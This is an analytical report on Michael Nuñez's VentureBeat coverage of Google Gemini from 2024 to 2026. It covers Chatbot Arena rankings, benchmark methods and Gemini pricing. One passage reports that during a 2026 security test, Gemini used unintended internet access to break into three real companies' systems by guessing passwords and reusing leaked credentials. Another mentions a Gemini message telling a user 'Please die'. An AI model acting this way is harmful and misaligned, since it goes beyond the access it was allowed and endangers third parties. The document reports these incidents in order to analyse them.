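# Michael Nuñez's reporting on Google Gemini and the race among frontier labs

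## Who Michael Nuñez is and what his Gemini coverage consists of

Michael Nuñez is an American technology journalist. From spring 2023 until late summer 2026 he was editorial director of VentureBeat, a news site for people who choose and buy AI systems for companies. His work there included reporting on Gemini, Google's family of AI models, and on Google's competition with OpenAI, Anthropic and the other frontier labs (the companies that build the most capable models).

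### Career

Nuñez grew up in the suburbs of Chicago and studied journalism at the University of Missouri. Big Valley Marketing's *Michael Nuñez, Editorial Director at VentureBeat*, an autumn 2024 episode of the podcast "Pressing Matters", describes what came next. He wrote for Time Out in Hong Kong, worked in Seoul, then took a job at an airline magazine in New York. Three months later, he learned that the airline's new owner would drop the publisher. He applied to Newsweek more or less by chance and became a technology reporter there. He then became technology editor of Popular Science. Chris Roush (2023), in *VentureBeat hires Nuñez as editorial director*, lists his later posts as tech editor at Gizmodo, deputy tech editor at Mashable, and associate editor at Forbes.

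Nuñez did his best-known work at Gizmodo. In May 2016 he reported that human curators as well as algorithms chose what appeared in Facebook's Trending Topics list, and that former workers said the team had routinely suppressed conservative news. Nuñez writes on his website that the reporting led to a formal letter from Senator John Thune to Mark Zuckerberg and to Facebook's dismissal of the whole Trending team that August.

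He left journalism after the pandemic began. He told the podcast he had become disenchanted with a public that could look at agreed facts and reject them. For two years he did marketing for Playground Global, a venture capital firm with investments in robotics and aerospace, a job he won partly by arguing that people wanted optimism about science and technology. In November 2022 he tried ChatGPT, which he compared to using Google for the first time. He turned down a better-paid offer from another venture firm and joined VentureBeat because it was "more squarely focused on AI". He remembered starting around February 2023; Roush reported the appointment on 1 April.

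On 4 September 2026, Roush (2026) reported in *VentureBeat editorial director departs* that Nuñez had left his post, but gave neither a reason nor a new employer. Charlene Gage's profile *Recipe Card* (2026), dated five days earlier, still described him as holding it.

### VentureBeat's readers and Nuñez's idea of journalism

VentureBeat's announcement of a new managing editor described the site's reader as "the enterprise technical decision-maker navigating the complexities of AI and data". MediaPost's *Karyne Levy Named Managing Editor Of 'VentureBeat'* identifies the writer as Matt Marshall, the site's founder and chief executive. Such a reader might be a head of engineering or data who has to decide which company's model to build on and is responsible for the spending. Marshall wanted to survey these readers and tell them which products their peers were using, so that VentureBeat would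 become a primary source for them.

That readership affects how VentureBeat frames the news. *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding* (Carl Franzen, 2026) covered software that hobbyists had made famous, and the rest of its headline includes "What it means for enterprises". The readership also affects the business. When VentureBeat spun off its video game site, Marshall told GamesBeat that the change would bring sharper insights for readers and "unparalleled results for our advertisers". AI companies want to reach VentureBeat's readers. This arrangement is common among trade publications, and it is a reason to check product claims elsewhere, though it doesn't prove that any given article is slanted.

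Nuñez has been open about his enthusiasm for AI. In his first month at VentureBeat, he sat on a panel about AI and the media at Microsoft's Silicon Valley offices, alongside journalists from Bloomberg, Reuters and other large outlets. He found them gloomy and decided to play what he called "the token evangelist". He told the audience that by the end of the year, AI would touch every piece of content VentureBeat produced. He admitted to Big Valley Marketing that he had spoken in "very hyperbolic terms" in the hope that somebody would tweet the line. Bloomberg then ran what he regarded as a takedown. In 2024 he said that his view had, if anything, hardened.

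Nuñez expected AI to take over much of the drafting and structuring of news stories. Speed would then be worth less, because everyone would have it, and original reporting would be worth more: knowing people, asking the right questions, getting the quote. Long-form journalism, which he had once hoped to write for Esquire, "feels dead to me already", he said, because nobody wants to scroll through 3,000 words. He also contrasted the formulaic copy of the wire services with the work of digital reporters, whose voice is so strong that readers cannot get the news without it. Such writing mixes report and opinion in the same sentences, which matters for anyone using his articles as evidence.

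### Gemini, its rivals and some basic terms

Gemini is a family of large language models built by Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. These programs learn patterns from large amounts of text and other data, then generate answers to requests. Google announced the first Gemini models in December 2023, a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The public can use Gemini in a chat app and in Google Search. Developers can also connect their own software to it and pay by use, and VentureBeat focused mostly on this developer service.

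For most of the period Nuñez covered, Google sold Gemini in versions called Pro (more capable), Flash (faster and cheaper) and Flash-Lite (cheapest). Google released Gemini 4 in autumn 2026 with different version names, including Carbon, Neon and Hydrogen.

Google's two recurring rivals in the coverage are OpenAI, with its GPT models, and Anthropic, with its Claude models. Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and several Chinese companies, including Alibaba, also compete. Google trailed OpenAI for much of 2023 and 2024. By May 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) was treating Google's recovery as a case study in how a giant company can remake itself, contrasting it with Microsoft, which had led in personal computers and then failed in mobile phones.

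A benchmark is a fixed test or ranking for comparing models. Many consist of questions with known answers, in subjects such as mathematics or programming, and a model's score is the share it gets right. Chatbot Arena, which appears in several of the articles, instead ranks models by having people vote between two anonymous answers. Dartmouth's *AI Model Benchmark Comparison*, a guide for the college's computer users, points out that the longer a test has been public, the more likely it is that its questions have leaked into the models' training data, so a near-perfect result may reflect exposure to the answers. Old tests also "saturate", meaning that every leading model scores so high that the test can no longer separate them. Making a test open lets anyone reproduce the results, but it also lets companies train against the questions.

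Models process text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. The context window is the number of tokens a model can take into account at once, including the request, any attached documents and the conversation so far. Willison reports in *Gemini 3.5 Flash* that the model accepts 1,048,576 input tokens. At roughly three quarters of an English word per token, that is nearly 800,000 words, or several long novels. Its answers are limited to 65,536 tokens.

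Tokens are also the unit of price. AI companies charge one rate for input, the tokens a developer sends, and a higher one for output, the tokens the model generates, and they state both in dollars per million. A small experiment shows how the arithmetic works. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *422 posts tagged “google”*, asked the Gemini 4 models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, which they do by writing out the drawing as code, and he printed the token count and the cost under each picture. Gemini 4 Hydrogen costs $1.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens. His request came to 40 tokens and the model's output to 5,311, so the bill was:

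(40 × $1.50 + 5,311 × $7.50) ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.0399, or about four cents.

Willison then raised the model's thinking setting from "high" to "xhigh" and repeated the request. Thinking is reasoning text that a model generates before its answer, and customers pay for it, as a Google executive explained to VentureBeat in 2025. At the same price per token, the model now produced 31,477 output tokens, which cost 23.61 cents, almost six times as much as before.

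So the cost of a piece of work depends on how many tokens the model uses as well as the price per token. Costs can also differ widely between companies that charge the same price. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the same price per token when Willison compared them with a new Gemini model, but the testing firm Artificial Analysis spent $5,324 to run its benchmark on Astra and $13,129 on Fable. A launch article that gives only the price list leaves out the number of tokens needed to finish the job, which is the number a buyer most needs.

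### The articles and their bylines

VentureBeat's articles circulate widely in copies that omit the writer's name, which makes them harder to attribute. Slashdot's *Google Gemini 1.5 Pro Leaps Ahead In AI Race, Challenging GPT-4o* reproduces an August 2024 report and credits only the outlet. OODA Loop carries the same text, also without a name. ETCentric's *Google Releases Gemini 2.0 in Shift Toward Agentic Era of AI* quotes "VentureBeat" without naming an individual. Nuñez's job is not enough to infer that he wrote these articles, because Franzen, the executive editor, covered the same topics, as Gage noted.

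The evidence is better for other articles. His VentureBeat author page, *Michael Nuñez*, listed his recent work in spring 2026, and his own website names some older pieces. A blog reposted the opening of the April 2025 article *Google’s Gemini 2.5 Flash introduces ‘thinking budgets’ that cut AI costs* (Nuñez, 2025) under his name.

It is unclear whether Nuñez wrote a November 2024 article about Chatbot Arena. He probably made its illustration, since the file name begins with "nuneybits", apparently a user name from the image generator Midjourney, and the illustrations on his author page have the same label. But an editorial director might well make pictures for colleagues' articles, so someone else may have written the text.

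| Date | Subject | Is the article by Nuñez? |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro takes first place on Chatbot Arena | Unconfirmed; Slashdot credits only VentureBeat |
| November 2024 | Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3, a model for molecular biology outside the Gemini family | Yes, on the website of Nuñez |
| November 2024 | An experimental Gemini model tops Chatbot Arena, amid doubts about testing | Unconfirmed; image label only |
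| December 2024 | Gemini 2.0 and Google's first Gemini agents | Unconfirmed; ETCentric credits only VentureBeat |
| April 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash and its thinking budgets | Yes, in the repost of Nuñez |
| July 2025 | Researchers at rival labs warn that they may lose the ability to understand AI | Yes, on the website of Nuñez |
| Spring 2026 | Deep Research and Deep Research Max, Gemini agents for long research tasks | Yes, on his VentureBeat page |
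| Spring 2026 | Gemini on a single server with no internet connection | Yes, on his VentureBeat page |

### How to read a launch report

Most of these articles report a product announcement, and they tend to follow one pattern. Nuñez opens by presenting the announcement as a move in a contest. He then gives scores or prices, quotes an executive, and discusses what the product means for business customers or the company's rivals. He ends with his own verdict. Not every article has every part. The November 2024 report on Chatbot Arena quotes no executive, while the April 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Flash relies heavily on an interview with one.

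In Nuñez's coverage, the race among AI labs is nearly always at a turning point. Of ten article summaries on his VentureBeat page in spring 2026, four use the verb "mark" to describe the news: it marks an inflection point, a watershed, a decisive response, or the most significant restructuring since 2019. Google's Deep Research agents are described as its "clearest bid yet" to become the backbone of corporate research. A reader can discount such phrases because they are the house style for any company's launch and include no measurements.

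Quotations from named speakers are those speakers' claims, and when the speaker works for Google, they are a seller's description of its own product. In the April 2025 article, for example, Nuñez attributes the description of Gemini 2.5 Flash as the "first fully hybrid reasoning model" to Google. Figures are the claims of whoever measured them, which may be the company itself or an outside body such as Chatbot Arena. Unattributed sentences are Nuñez's own judgement, especially interpretive ones such as the statement that a result "reveals a fundamental problem in AI evaluation", and they deserve as much weight as the surrounding facts support.

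The first sentence of the November 2024 article cites "industry experts" who warn that traditional tests may no longer measure what AI can do, but VentureBeat doesn't name them or quote them in the paragraphs that follow. The criticism rests on one real finding, that Gemini's rank dropped once researchers adjusted for the length and formatting of its answers, and on the writer's interpretation of it. The warning may well be right, but it is safer to treat it as one journalist's view than as a consensus in the field.

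Where Google's own text survives, comparing it with the coverage can show whether the enthusiasm came from the company or the press. In December 2024, Google's *Introducing Gemini 2.0* presented Project Mariner, an agent that operates a web browser, as an early research prototype. The phrase "an ambitious leap toward AI systems that can independently complete complex tasks" came from VentureBeat, as quoted in ETCentric's account of the same launch.

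## August to December 2024: leaderboard wins, doubts about testing and the first Gemini agents

In the second half of 2024, VentureBeat covered two Gemini models that took first place on Chatbot Arena. It then covered Gemini 2.0, which Google used to build its first Gemini agents (AI systems that carry out a task in several steps). Nuñez may not have written any of the three articles.

### August: a lead of 14 points

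In early August 2024, Google let developers try an experimental version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. VentureBeat reported that it led Chatbot Arena with a score of 1300, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o (1286) and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (1271). The article called the release "a major leap forward in the company's AI capabilities" and said it had "sent shockwaves through the tech community", citing one Reddit user who found the model "insanely good" and a post by Simon Tokumine of the Gemini team.

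An Arena score summarises visitors' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. Counting wins alone would be unfair to a model that met strong opponents, so the Arena estimates the strengths of all the models together, choosing the set that best fits the votes. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 also used in sports rankings. *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains that LMSYS, the research group behind the site, switched to this method from Elo, the chess rating system, because the new ratings were much more stable. VentureBeat still wrote "ELO score" eight months later. That does little harm, because the site scales its numbers to look like chess ratings, a step that its present operator, Arena, calls "purely cosmetic".

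In the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. On the Arena's scale, 400 extra points mean ten times the strength. If d is A's score minus B's, the share of votes that A should win, leaving ties aside, is:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Equal scores give 50%. For Gemini against GPT-4o, d is 14:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−14/400)) = 1 / (1 + 0.923) = 0.52

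So Gemini should win about 52 votes in 100 against GPT-4o and, with its 29-point lead, about 54 in 100 against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Few readers of "major leap forward" would guess that the leads were this narrow.

The phrase is easier to defend as a comparison with Google's own earlier models, which is how VentureBeat worded it. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), dated 28 August, ranks the May version of Gemini 1.5 Pro tenth and the August version joint second with two other models, which is real progress in under three months. But a newer OpenAI model already held first place, so Google's lead had lasted less than four weeks.

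VentureBeat also told its business readers about the model's "standout feature", a context window of up to two million tokens. The Arena result doesn't show how well the model handles inputs of that length. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a critical study of the site, notes that it limits requests to 12,000 characters, or roughly 3,000 tokens. A company that wanted Gemini to read long contracts or large codebases would have had to test that itself.

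VentureBeat gave safety one short paragraph, writing that concerns about "AI safety, ethical use, and potential misuse" stay prominent in public debate as models become more sophisticated. It named no particular risk, cited no safety test and quoted no critic. It then presented the early release as a kind of precaution, since feedback from developers would help Google "address potential issues" before a wider launch.

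### November: first place, or fourth

On 14 November Google returned to the top of the leaderboard with another experimental model, Gemini-Exp-1114. VentureBeat's headline placed it "over OpenAI", but the text reported that it had "matched" GPT-4o after more than 6,000 votes. The article gave Gemini's score, 1344, but not GPT-4o's.

"Matched" is the safer word because, with 6,000 votes between two equally good models, chance can easily move the result by 1.3 percentage points in either direction, or about nine points on the Arena's scale. A model that leads by less than that may be no better than the one below it. VentureBeat also called a 40-point gain over earlier Gemini versions "dramatic". By the formula above, that gain means voters would prefer the new model to its predecessor about 56% of the time.

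Nuñez's tone was far more sceptical than in August, mainly because Gemini dropped from first place to fourth under style control, the Arena's adjustment for length and formatting.

LMSYS had introduced this adjustment in August to explain some odd results, such as the high rank of GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model. If a weaker but much longer answer, with headings and bullet points, beats a correct but curt one, LMSYS can't tell from the vote alone whether the visitor liked the content or the presentation. It therefore added to its calculation the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headings, bold passages and lists.

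The calculation divides each difference between two answers by their combined total. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (20/60), but only 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 (20/1,020). The calculation then uses all the votes to estimate how much each feature raises an answer's chance of winning. It attributes that effect to style and bases the model's adjusted score on the rest.

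Length had the largest estimated effect, at 0.249, eight times that of lists, which ranked second. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell from sixth place to eleventh and xAI's Grok-2-mini from sixth to eighteenth, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from sixth to fourth. The August version of Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed tied for second, so the style objection is weaker against Google's summer result than against its autumn one.

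Style control can also remove real differences in quality. LMSYS warned that its analysis was only observational, based on patterns in existing votes rather than an experiment. A worked solution to a mathematics problem is longer than a bare answer and often more likely to be right, so the adjustment may count some of its quality as style. VentureBeat called length and formatting "superficial factors", a stronger claim than the method supports.

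### The safety argument and the "Please die" exchange

VentureBeat used Gemini's fall to fourth place to argue more broadly that leaderboards reward surface features. It said companies optimise their models to win them and may neglect safety, reliability and practical usefulness as a result.

The article's main evidence on safety was a conversation, widely shared online, in which Gemini had generated a message telling a user "you are not needed" and "Please die" two days before the new model came out. The article at first suggested that the new, top-ranked model was responsible. In a correction on the afternoon of 15 November, VentureBeat attributed the message to Google's "advanced" Gemini model and noted that the message predated the release.

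The correction weakened the argument considerably. VentureBeat had first reported that the model at the top of the ranking had also told somebody to die. In the corrected version, these were two different models, although VentureBeat still described the older one as Google's "former leading" model.

Style control supports the claim that leaderboards reward surface features, with the reservation about length and quality, but it doesn't show whether Google deliberately tuned Gemini to write that way. The "Please die" message is good evidence for VentureBeat's modest point that a model can score well with voters and still produce something dangerous. A model that generates an appalling message once in a million conversations would lose almost no votes on the Arena.

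But one message can't show that the pursuit of rankings caused Google to neglect safety. Showing that would take evidence such as a comparison of a model's harmful answers before and after a company tuned it for the Arena, or testimony that managers had cut safety work to win votes. VentureBeat had neither. It did qualify its claim with the phrase "potentially neglecting", but readers could easily miss the "potentially" among sentences about a "crisis" in AI development.

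### Do companies tune their models for the Arena?

The middle step of the argument, that companies optimise for leaderboards, has better support now than in 2024. Both companies and investors cared about the results. Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick (2024) opened a Google post about price cuts, *Gemini 1.5 Flash price drop with tuning rollout complete, and more*, by recalling that the August model had "ranked #1". Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, wrote that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by these scores.

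The criticism he was explaining came from Singh and colleagues, who examined data on two million Arena votes, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of them disclose that they work at Cohere, an AI company whose own models compete on the site. The researchers found that the Arena let companies test several unreleased versions of a model at once and publish only the score of the version they chose. In a sample of votes from January to March 2025, they identified 27 such versions from Meta and 10 from Google.

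They also point to the week of VentureBeat's article. Gemini-Exp-1114 took the lead on 14 November, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and another Gemini version, Exp-1121, regained first place the next day. Singh and colleagues infer that Google was testing several versions side by side, because a week is too short to develop a new model. The inference is plausible, but they did not observe this directly, since their sample of private versions begins in January 2025.

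Private testing can raise a score even when no version is better than the others. Every score is partly luck, because it depends on which visitors voted and what they asked. A company that enters ten versions and publishes the best result will tend to publish a lucky one. Singh and colleagues tested this on the live site by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four models from other companies or laboratories ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

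The Arena's operators disputed much of this. In LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, they pointed out that the margins of error on the two identical copies overlap, so the difference was statistical noise. That is correct, but a company exploits this noise when it can keep the higher of two scores. The operators added that their rules on private testing had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could test privately.

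The two sides disagree most about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation, but their paper reports the result inconsistently. In one passage the gain is about 100 points from testing ten versions, and in another it is about 50 points from testing twenty. LMArena replied that the simulated gain depended on how widely the researchers had chosen to spread the scores. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink to nothing as new votes came in. LMArena's figure is the more credible estimate of the gain from luck alone. But 11 points is most of the 14-point lead that VentureBeat had reported in August, so even a temporary advantage of that size could decide who gets the headline on launch day.

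Luck explains only part of a version's lead, because versions of a model usually do differ. If a company keeps the version that Arena voters like best, its advantage doesn't fade with more votes. LMArena thinks the system is working properly when this happens, because the site is helping companies find their best model. Singh and colleagues answer that such a model may only be the best at pleasing Arena voters.

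They tested that possibility by training three copies of a small model on different mixtures of data. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons against a Meta model of similar size on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests taken from the Arena. The copy trained on 30% Arena data won 42.7%, and the one trained on 70% won 49.9%. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the three scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the Arena data brought no general improvement. LMArena objected that another AI model, not human voters, had judged the ArenaHard answers, so the experiment couldn't establish anything certain about scores on the Arena itself. The objection limits the claim but doesn't explain away the pattern, since Singh and colleagues report that ArenaHard results closely track the human rankings.

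LMArena promised changes. If a company had tested more than ten versions at once, the site would mark the winner's score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in after release.

This makes VentureBeat's suspicion about incentives look well founded. Google had a reason to tune for the Arena and the means to do it, including an estimated 19.2% of all the site's data. But neither Singh and colleagues nor LMArena measured harmful answers, so the idea that chasing votes leads to neglecting safety remains a conjecture.

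### December: agents and their risks

Google announced Gemini 2.0 on 11 December 2024, and VentureBeat's coverage shifted from rankings to agents. Google showed three prototypes. Project Astra was a general assistant that could remember up to ten minutes of a session, Jules was for programmers, and Project Mariner, the browser agent, was an extension for Chrome.

Mariner completed 83.5% of the tasks in WebVoyager, which tests whether an agent can finish whole jobs on real websites. Jaclyn Konzelmann, a director of product management at Google Labs, gave the figure and called it "impressive". VentureBeat also called the score impressive and a significant improvement on earlier attempts, but didn't give any earlier score.

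Mariner's 83.5% success rate means it failed about one task in six. If a user gave it five such tasks, each with the same independent chance of success, it would complete all five only 41% of the time (0.835⁵). That may be acceptable for a research prototype with somebody watching, but not for an assistant that books travel unattended. Axios' *Gemini 2.0 is the next chapter for Google AI* pointed out that agents needed to become more accurate before they could work reliably with less human supervision, which VentureBeat's coverage did not mention.

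Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told Axios that he saw "evidence of diminishing returns" across the industry from making language models bigger, but thought the improvements were still meaningful. VentureBeat had gone further in November, suggesting that the field might be nearing "fundamental limits with current approaches", but progress over the following two years has not supported that.

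In its December article, VentureBeat wrote that autonomous systems bring "inherently greater safety concerns". There is good reason to think so, because a person can ignore a chatbot's bad advice, whereas an agent may have sent the message or made the purchase before anyone notices the mistake. VentureBeat did not give this reason or describe any particular danger.

VentureBeat relayed Google's assurances that it had built safety measures into the agents, was testing them with trusted users and would release them gradually. Shrestha Basu Mallick, a product manager for Gemini, said that "the only way to build AI is to be responsible from the start". VentureBeat reasonably took the gradual release as a sign that Google was aware of the risks. But it quoted no outside researcher and gave no results from safety tests, so readers had only Google's word that the precautions were adequate.

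Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that in May 2026 Gemini broke into the systems of three real companies while Irregular, an outside security firm, was testing it. Gemini was supposed to extract information from a fictional company inside a closed environment, but the fictional company shared its name with a real one, and Gemini had internet access that Irregular had not intended. In one case it guessed passwords until it got in, and in the other two it used login details from a public repository. It stopped once it identified the companies as real. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, adds that it reportedly retrieved no information.

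Human error in setting up the test played a large part in the incidents, which were unrelated to leaderboards. They still affect how far a reader can rely on a company's own account of its precautions. Irregular says it notified the AI labs concerned in late July. Google publicly confirmed the break-ins on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal reported them.

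## January to June 2025: free access, thinking budgets and the price of Gemini

In August 2024 Google cut the price of Gemini 1.5 Flash by 78% for input and 71% for output, as Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick announced. The new rates, $0.075 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million output tokens, were half what OpenAI charged for GPT-4o mini. In *Gemini 1.5 Flash price drop*, Willison (2024) described the "pricing war" among small, fast models as "red hot".

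VentureBeat covered three more Gemini releases in the first half of 2025, and price was a selling point in each. Nuñez wrote the April article, but whether he wrote the January and June articles is unconfirmed.

### January: free, or $200 a month

On 21 January 2025 Google updated Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, an experimental model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. VentureBeat reported that the model scored 73.3% on the AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, and 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. VentureBeat called these scores "new performance records" and mentioned several paragraphs later that OpenAI's o3 had scored 87.7% on GPQA Diamond.

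OpenAI had announced o3 but not yet released it, so VentureBeat might have meant a record among models that people could use. Even that is doubtful, because two models already available scored higher on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (Jan 2025)* gives the model 134 points, against 141 for OpenAI's o1 and 139 for DeepSeek-R1. It ranked fourth of 89 models at its release, a good result for a model from Google's cheaper line, and it did take first place on Chatbot Arena.

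VentureBeat then compared Google's free access with "OpenAI's $200 monthly subscription", but these were different kinds of product. The $200 bought a month of ChatGPT Pro, a finished chat service with several models and features. Google was offering a trial of one experimental model, with usage limits, mainly to developers. *Gemini Thinks Faster*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that developers' software could use the model for free only while Google labelled it "experimental".

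A fairer comparison is with what OpenAI charged developers. *Google adds Thinking Mode to Flash 2.0*, another DeepLearning.AI item, gives the price of o1 as $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. A developer trying o1 on 100,000 tokens of each would have paid $7.50, so free access saved only a few dollars on a small trial.

Free use also had a drawback that VentureBeat did not mention. Google stated on its May 2025 price page that it used content from the free tier, but not from paying customers, to improve its products. This gave companies that wanted to test the model on confidential contracts a good reason to pay.

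VentureBeat was also impressed that the model "shows its work", which it said would help users verify conclusions. It quoted Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, on "reduced contradictions between the model's thoughts and final answers". Dean's wording implies that some contradictions remained, and whether anyone can trust this visible reasoning became a separate topic that July.

The free trial did not show what Google would eventually charge for thinking. In December 2024 the journalist Timothy B. Lee had written in his newsletter, Understanding AI, that he expected Google to charge a premium, since OpenAI's cheapest thinking model cost 40 times as much as Gemini 1.5 Flash.

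### April: thinking budgets and the "600%" cut

Lee was right about the premium. On 17 April 2025 Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with two prices for output. Nuñez's report on the release included an interview with Tulsee Doshi, who ran product management for Gemini.

The model's new control was the thinking budget, a number from 0 to 24,576 that the developer sends with a request. At 0, the model answers straight away. At any higher number, it may first generate up to that many thinking tokens. It usually stops well below the limit on easy questions because Google trained it to judge how much reasoning a request needs. According to *Start building with Gemini 2.5 Flash* (Doshi, 2025), translating "thank you" into Spanish takes little thinking, finding the odds of rolling a seven with two dice takes a moderate amount, and calculating the maximum bending stress in a loaded steel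 beam takes a lot.

Input cost $0.15 per million tokens. Output cost $0.60 per million with thinking turned off and $3.50 with it on. A developer could therefore work out the most that thinking would add to a single request:

24,576 × $3.50 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.086, or just under nine cents.

Google's sample code sets the budget at 1,024 tokens, or about a third of a cent per request. For a company that handles millions of requests, a firm limit like this may be worth more than a low average price.

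The headline on the article said that thinking budgets "cut AI costs by 600% when turned down". A price cannot fall by more than 100%, at which point the product is free. The real reduction in the output price is:

($3.50 − $0.60) ÷ $3.50 = 0.83, or 83%.

The 600% seems to come from the price ratio, $3.50 ÷ $0.60 = 5.8, which VentureBeat correctly described in the text as a "nearly sixfold price difference". Editors often write headlines, so the mistake may not be Nuñez's, though he was the editorial director.

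The 83% saving applies only to output tokens. A company that wanted 400-token summaries of 5,000 reports, each 2,000 tokens (about 1,500 words) long, would use 10 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens. Assuming the same token count, the job costs $8.50 with thinking on and $2.70 with it off, a saving of 68%.

Thinking increases the number of tokens as well as the price of each one. An answer of 500 tokens cost $0.0003 without thinking. If the model first generated 2,000 thinking tokens, the developer paid the higher rate on all 2,500 tokens, for a total of $0.00875, about 29 times as much. So the sixfold difference in rates understates how much a developer could save by turning thinking off for questions that don't need it.

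Nuñez did not compare the new prices with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model that Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced. The older model cost developers $0.10 for input and $0.40 for output, so the new one cost 50% more even with thinking off. Google argued that the new model performed better, which may justify the increase, but few readers of a headline about falling costs would expect prices to have risen.

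Doshi told Nuñez in the interview that developers who used the model through their own software could see how many thinking tokens it had generated but could not read them. They were paying $3.50 per million tokens for this hidden text. The restriction contrasts with January's praise for a model that shows its work.

The article also gave scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by specialists in many subjects:

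| Model | Score on Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o4-mini | 14.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 8.6% |

Gemini answered roughly one question in eight correctly (12.1%), and all four models were failing the exam. Nuñez presented the scores fairly, including the loss to o4-mini, but he did not give the thinking budget behind them. This matters because Google's own charts show quality rising with the budget. A buyer who expected the 12.1% score at the $0.60 price could have been disappointed.

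Gemini also scored 88.0% on the 2024 AIME but 78.0% on the 2025 one. The newer exam may have been harder, or the older one may have leaked into the training data. The article listed both figures without comment, then cited unnamed "industry analysts" for the view that Google was closing the gap with its competitors.

Its comparison of audiences had a similar weakness, because it set more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users against an estimated 250 to 275 million monthly Gemini users. The Gemini figure included people who opened it only once a month, so the real gap was wider than the comparison showed. Google was trying to close the gap with more free access, and on the same day it made its paid Gemini Advanced plan free for American college students until spring 2026.

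### Who wrote the GPT-4.1 price report?

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 at lower prices three days before the Gemini 2.5 Flash release, and VentureBeat covered the launch as the possible start of a price war. Nuñez did not write that report, though it resembles his work in subject and tone. Low (2025), who reposted it on his blog as *OpenAI Slashes Prices For GPT 4.1, Igniting Big Tech AI Price War*, credits Bryson Masse.

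Masse's prices can be compared with Google's. GPT-4.1 cost $2 for input and $8 for output, which OpenAI's *GPT-4.1* confirms, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 and $15. The smallest version, GPT-4.1 nano, cost $0.10 and $0.40, the same as Gemini 2.0 Flash. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Debuts Cheaper GPT-4.1 Models to Attract Enterprise Clients*, OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was 26% cheaper than the earlier GPT-4o for a typical query.

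Masse criticized Google in VentureBeat, citing a warning from a firm called Prompt Shield that Gemini's tiered prices could turn into "financial nightmares" because Gemini 2.5 Pro cost more once a request passed 200,000 tokens. His table shows the input price doubling at that point, from $1.25 to $2.50, and the output price rising by half, from $10 to $15. The warning matters to companies that send very long documents, but the 5,000 short reports would never reach the threshold. At equal token counts, they would cost $32.50 on Gemini 2.5 Pro and $36 on GPT-4.1. Since Gemini 2.5 Pro generates thinking tokens and GPT-4.1 doesn't, the actual Gemini bill could easily have been larger.

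Prompt Shield's other, more serious complaint was that Gemini had no automatic shut-off for spending, so an attacker could run up a customer's bill by flooding the customer's service with requests.

Masse expected Anthropic, Google and xAI to "scramble to keep pace" with OpenAI's cuts. Two months later Google changed its prices, raising them for many customers.

### June: one price for all output

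On 17 June 2025 Google declared Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash stable and ready for general use. *Gemini 2.5* (Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick, 2025) announced new prices for Flash at the same time. The input price doubled from $0.15 to $0.30 per million tokens, and all output now cost $2.50 per million, with or without thinking. Google also introduced Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite at $0.10 for input and $0.40 for output.

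Here is the job of 5,000 reports at each price, with the token count held constant:

| Model and setting | Input (10 million tokens) | Output (2 million tokens) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 Flash before, thinking off | $1.50 | $1.20 | $2.70 |
| 2.5 Flash before, thinking on | $1.50 | $7.00 | $8.50 |
| 2.5 Flash after, either setting | $3.00 | $5.00 | $8.00 |
| 2.5 Flash-Lite | $1.00 | $0.80 | $1.80 |

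A company that used thinking saved 50 cents, or 6%, but one that had turned thinking off, the option promoted in the April headline, now paid almost three times as much. Developers could still set the budget to 0 to avoid generating thinking tokens, but they no longer got a discount on the remaining tokens.

Every customer who used Flash without thinking paid more. The price doubled for jobs that were nearly all input and slightly more than quadrupled for jobs that were nearly all output. Customers who used thinking paid $0.15 more per million input tokens and $1 less per million output tokens, so they saved money only if their output tokens exceeded 15% of their input tokens. If the summaries had been 100 tokens long instead of 400, the price of the job would have risen from $3.25 to $4.25 even with thinking on.

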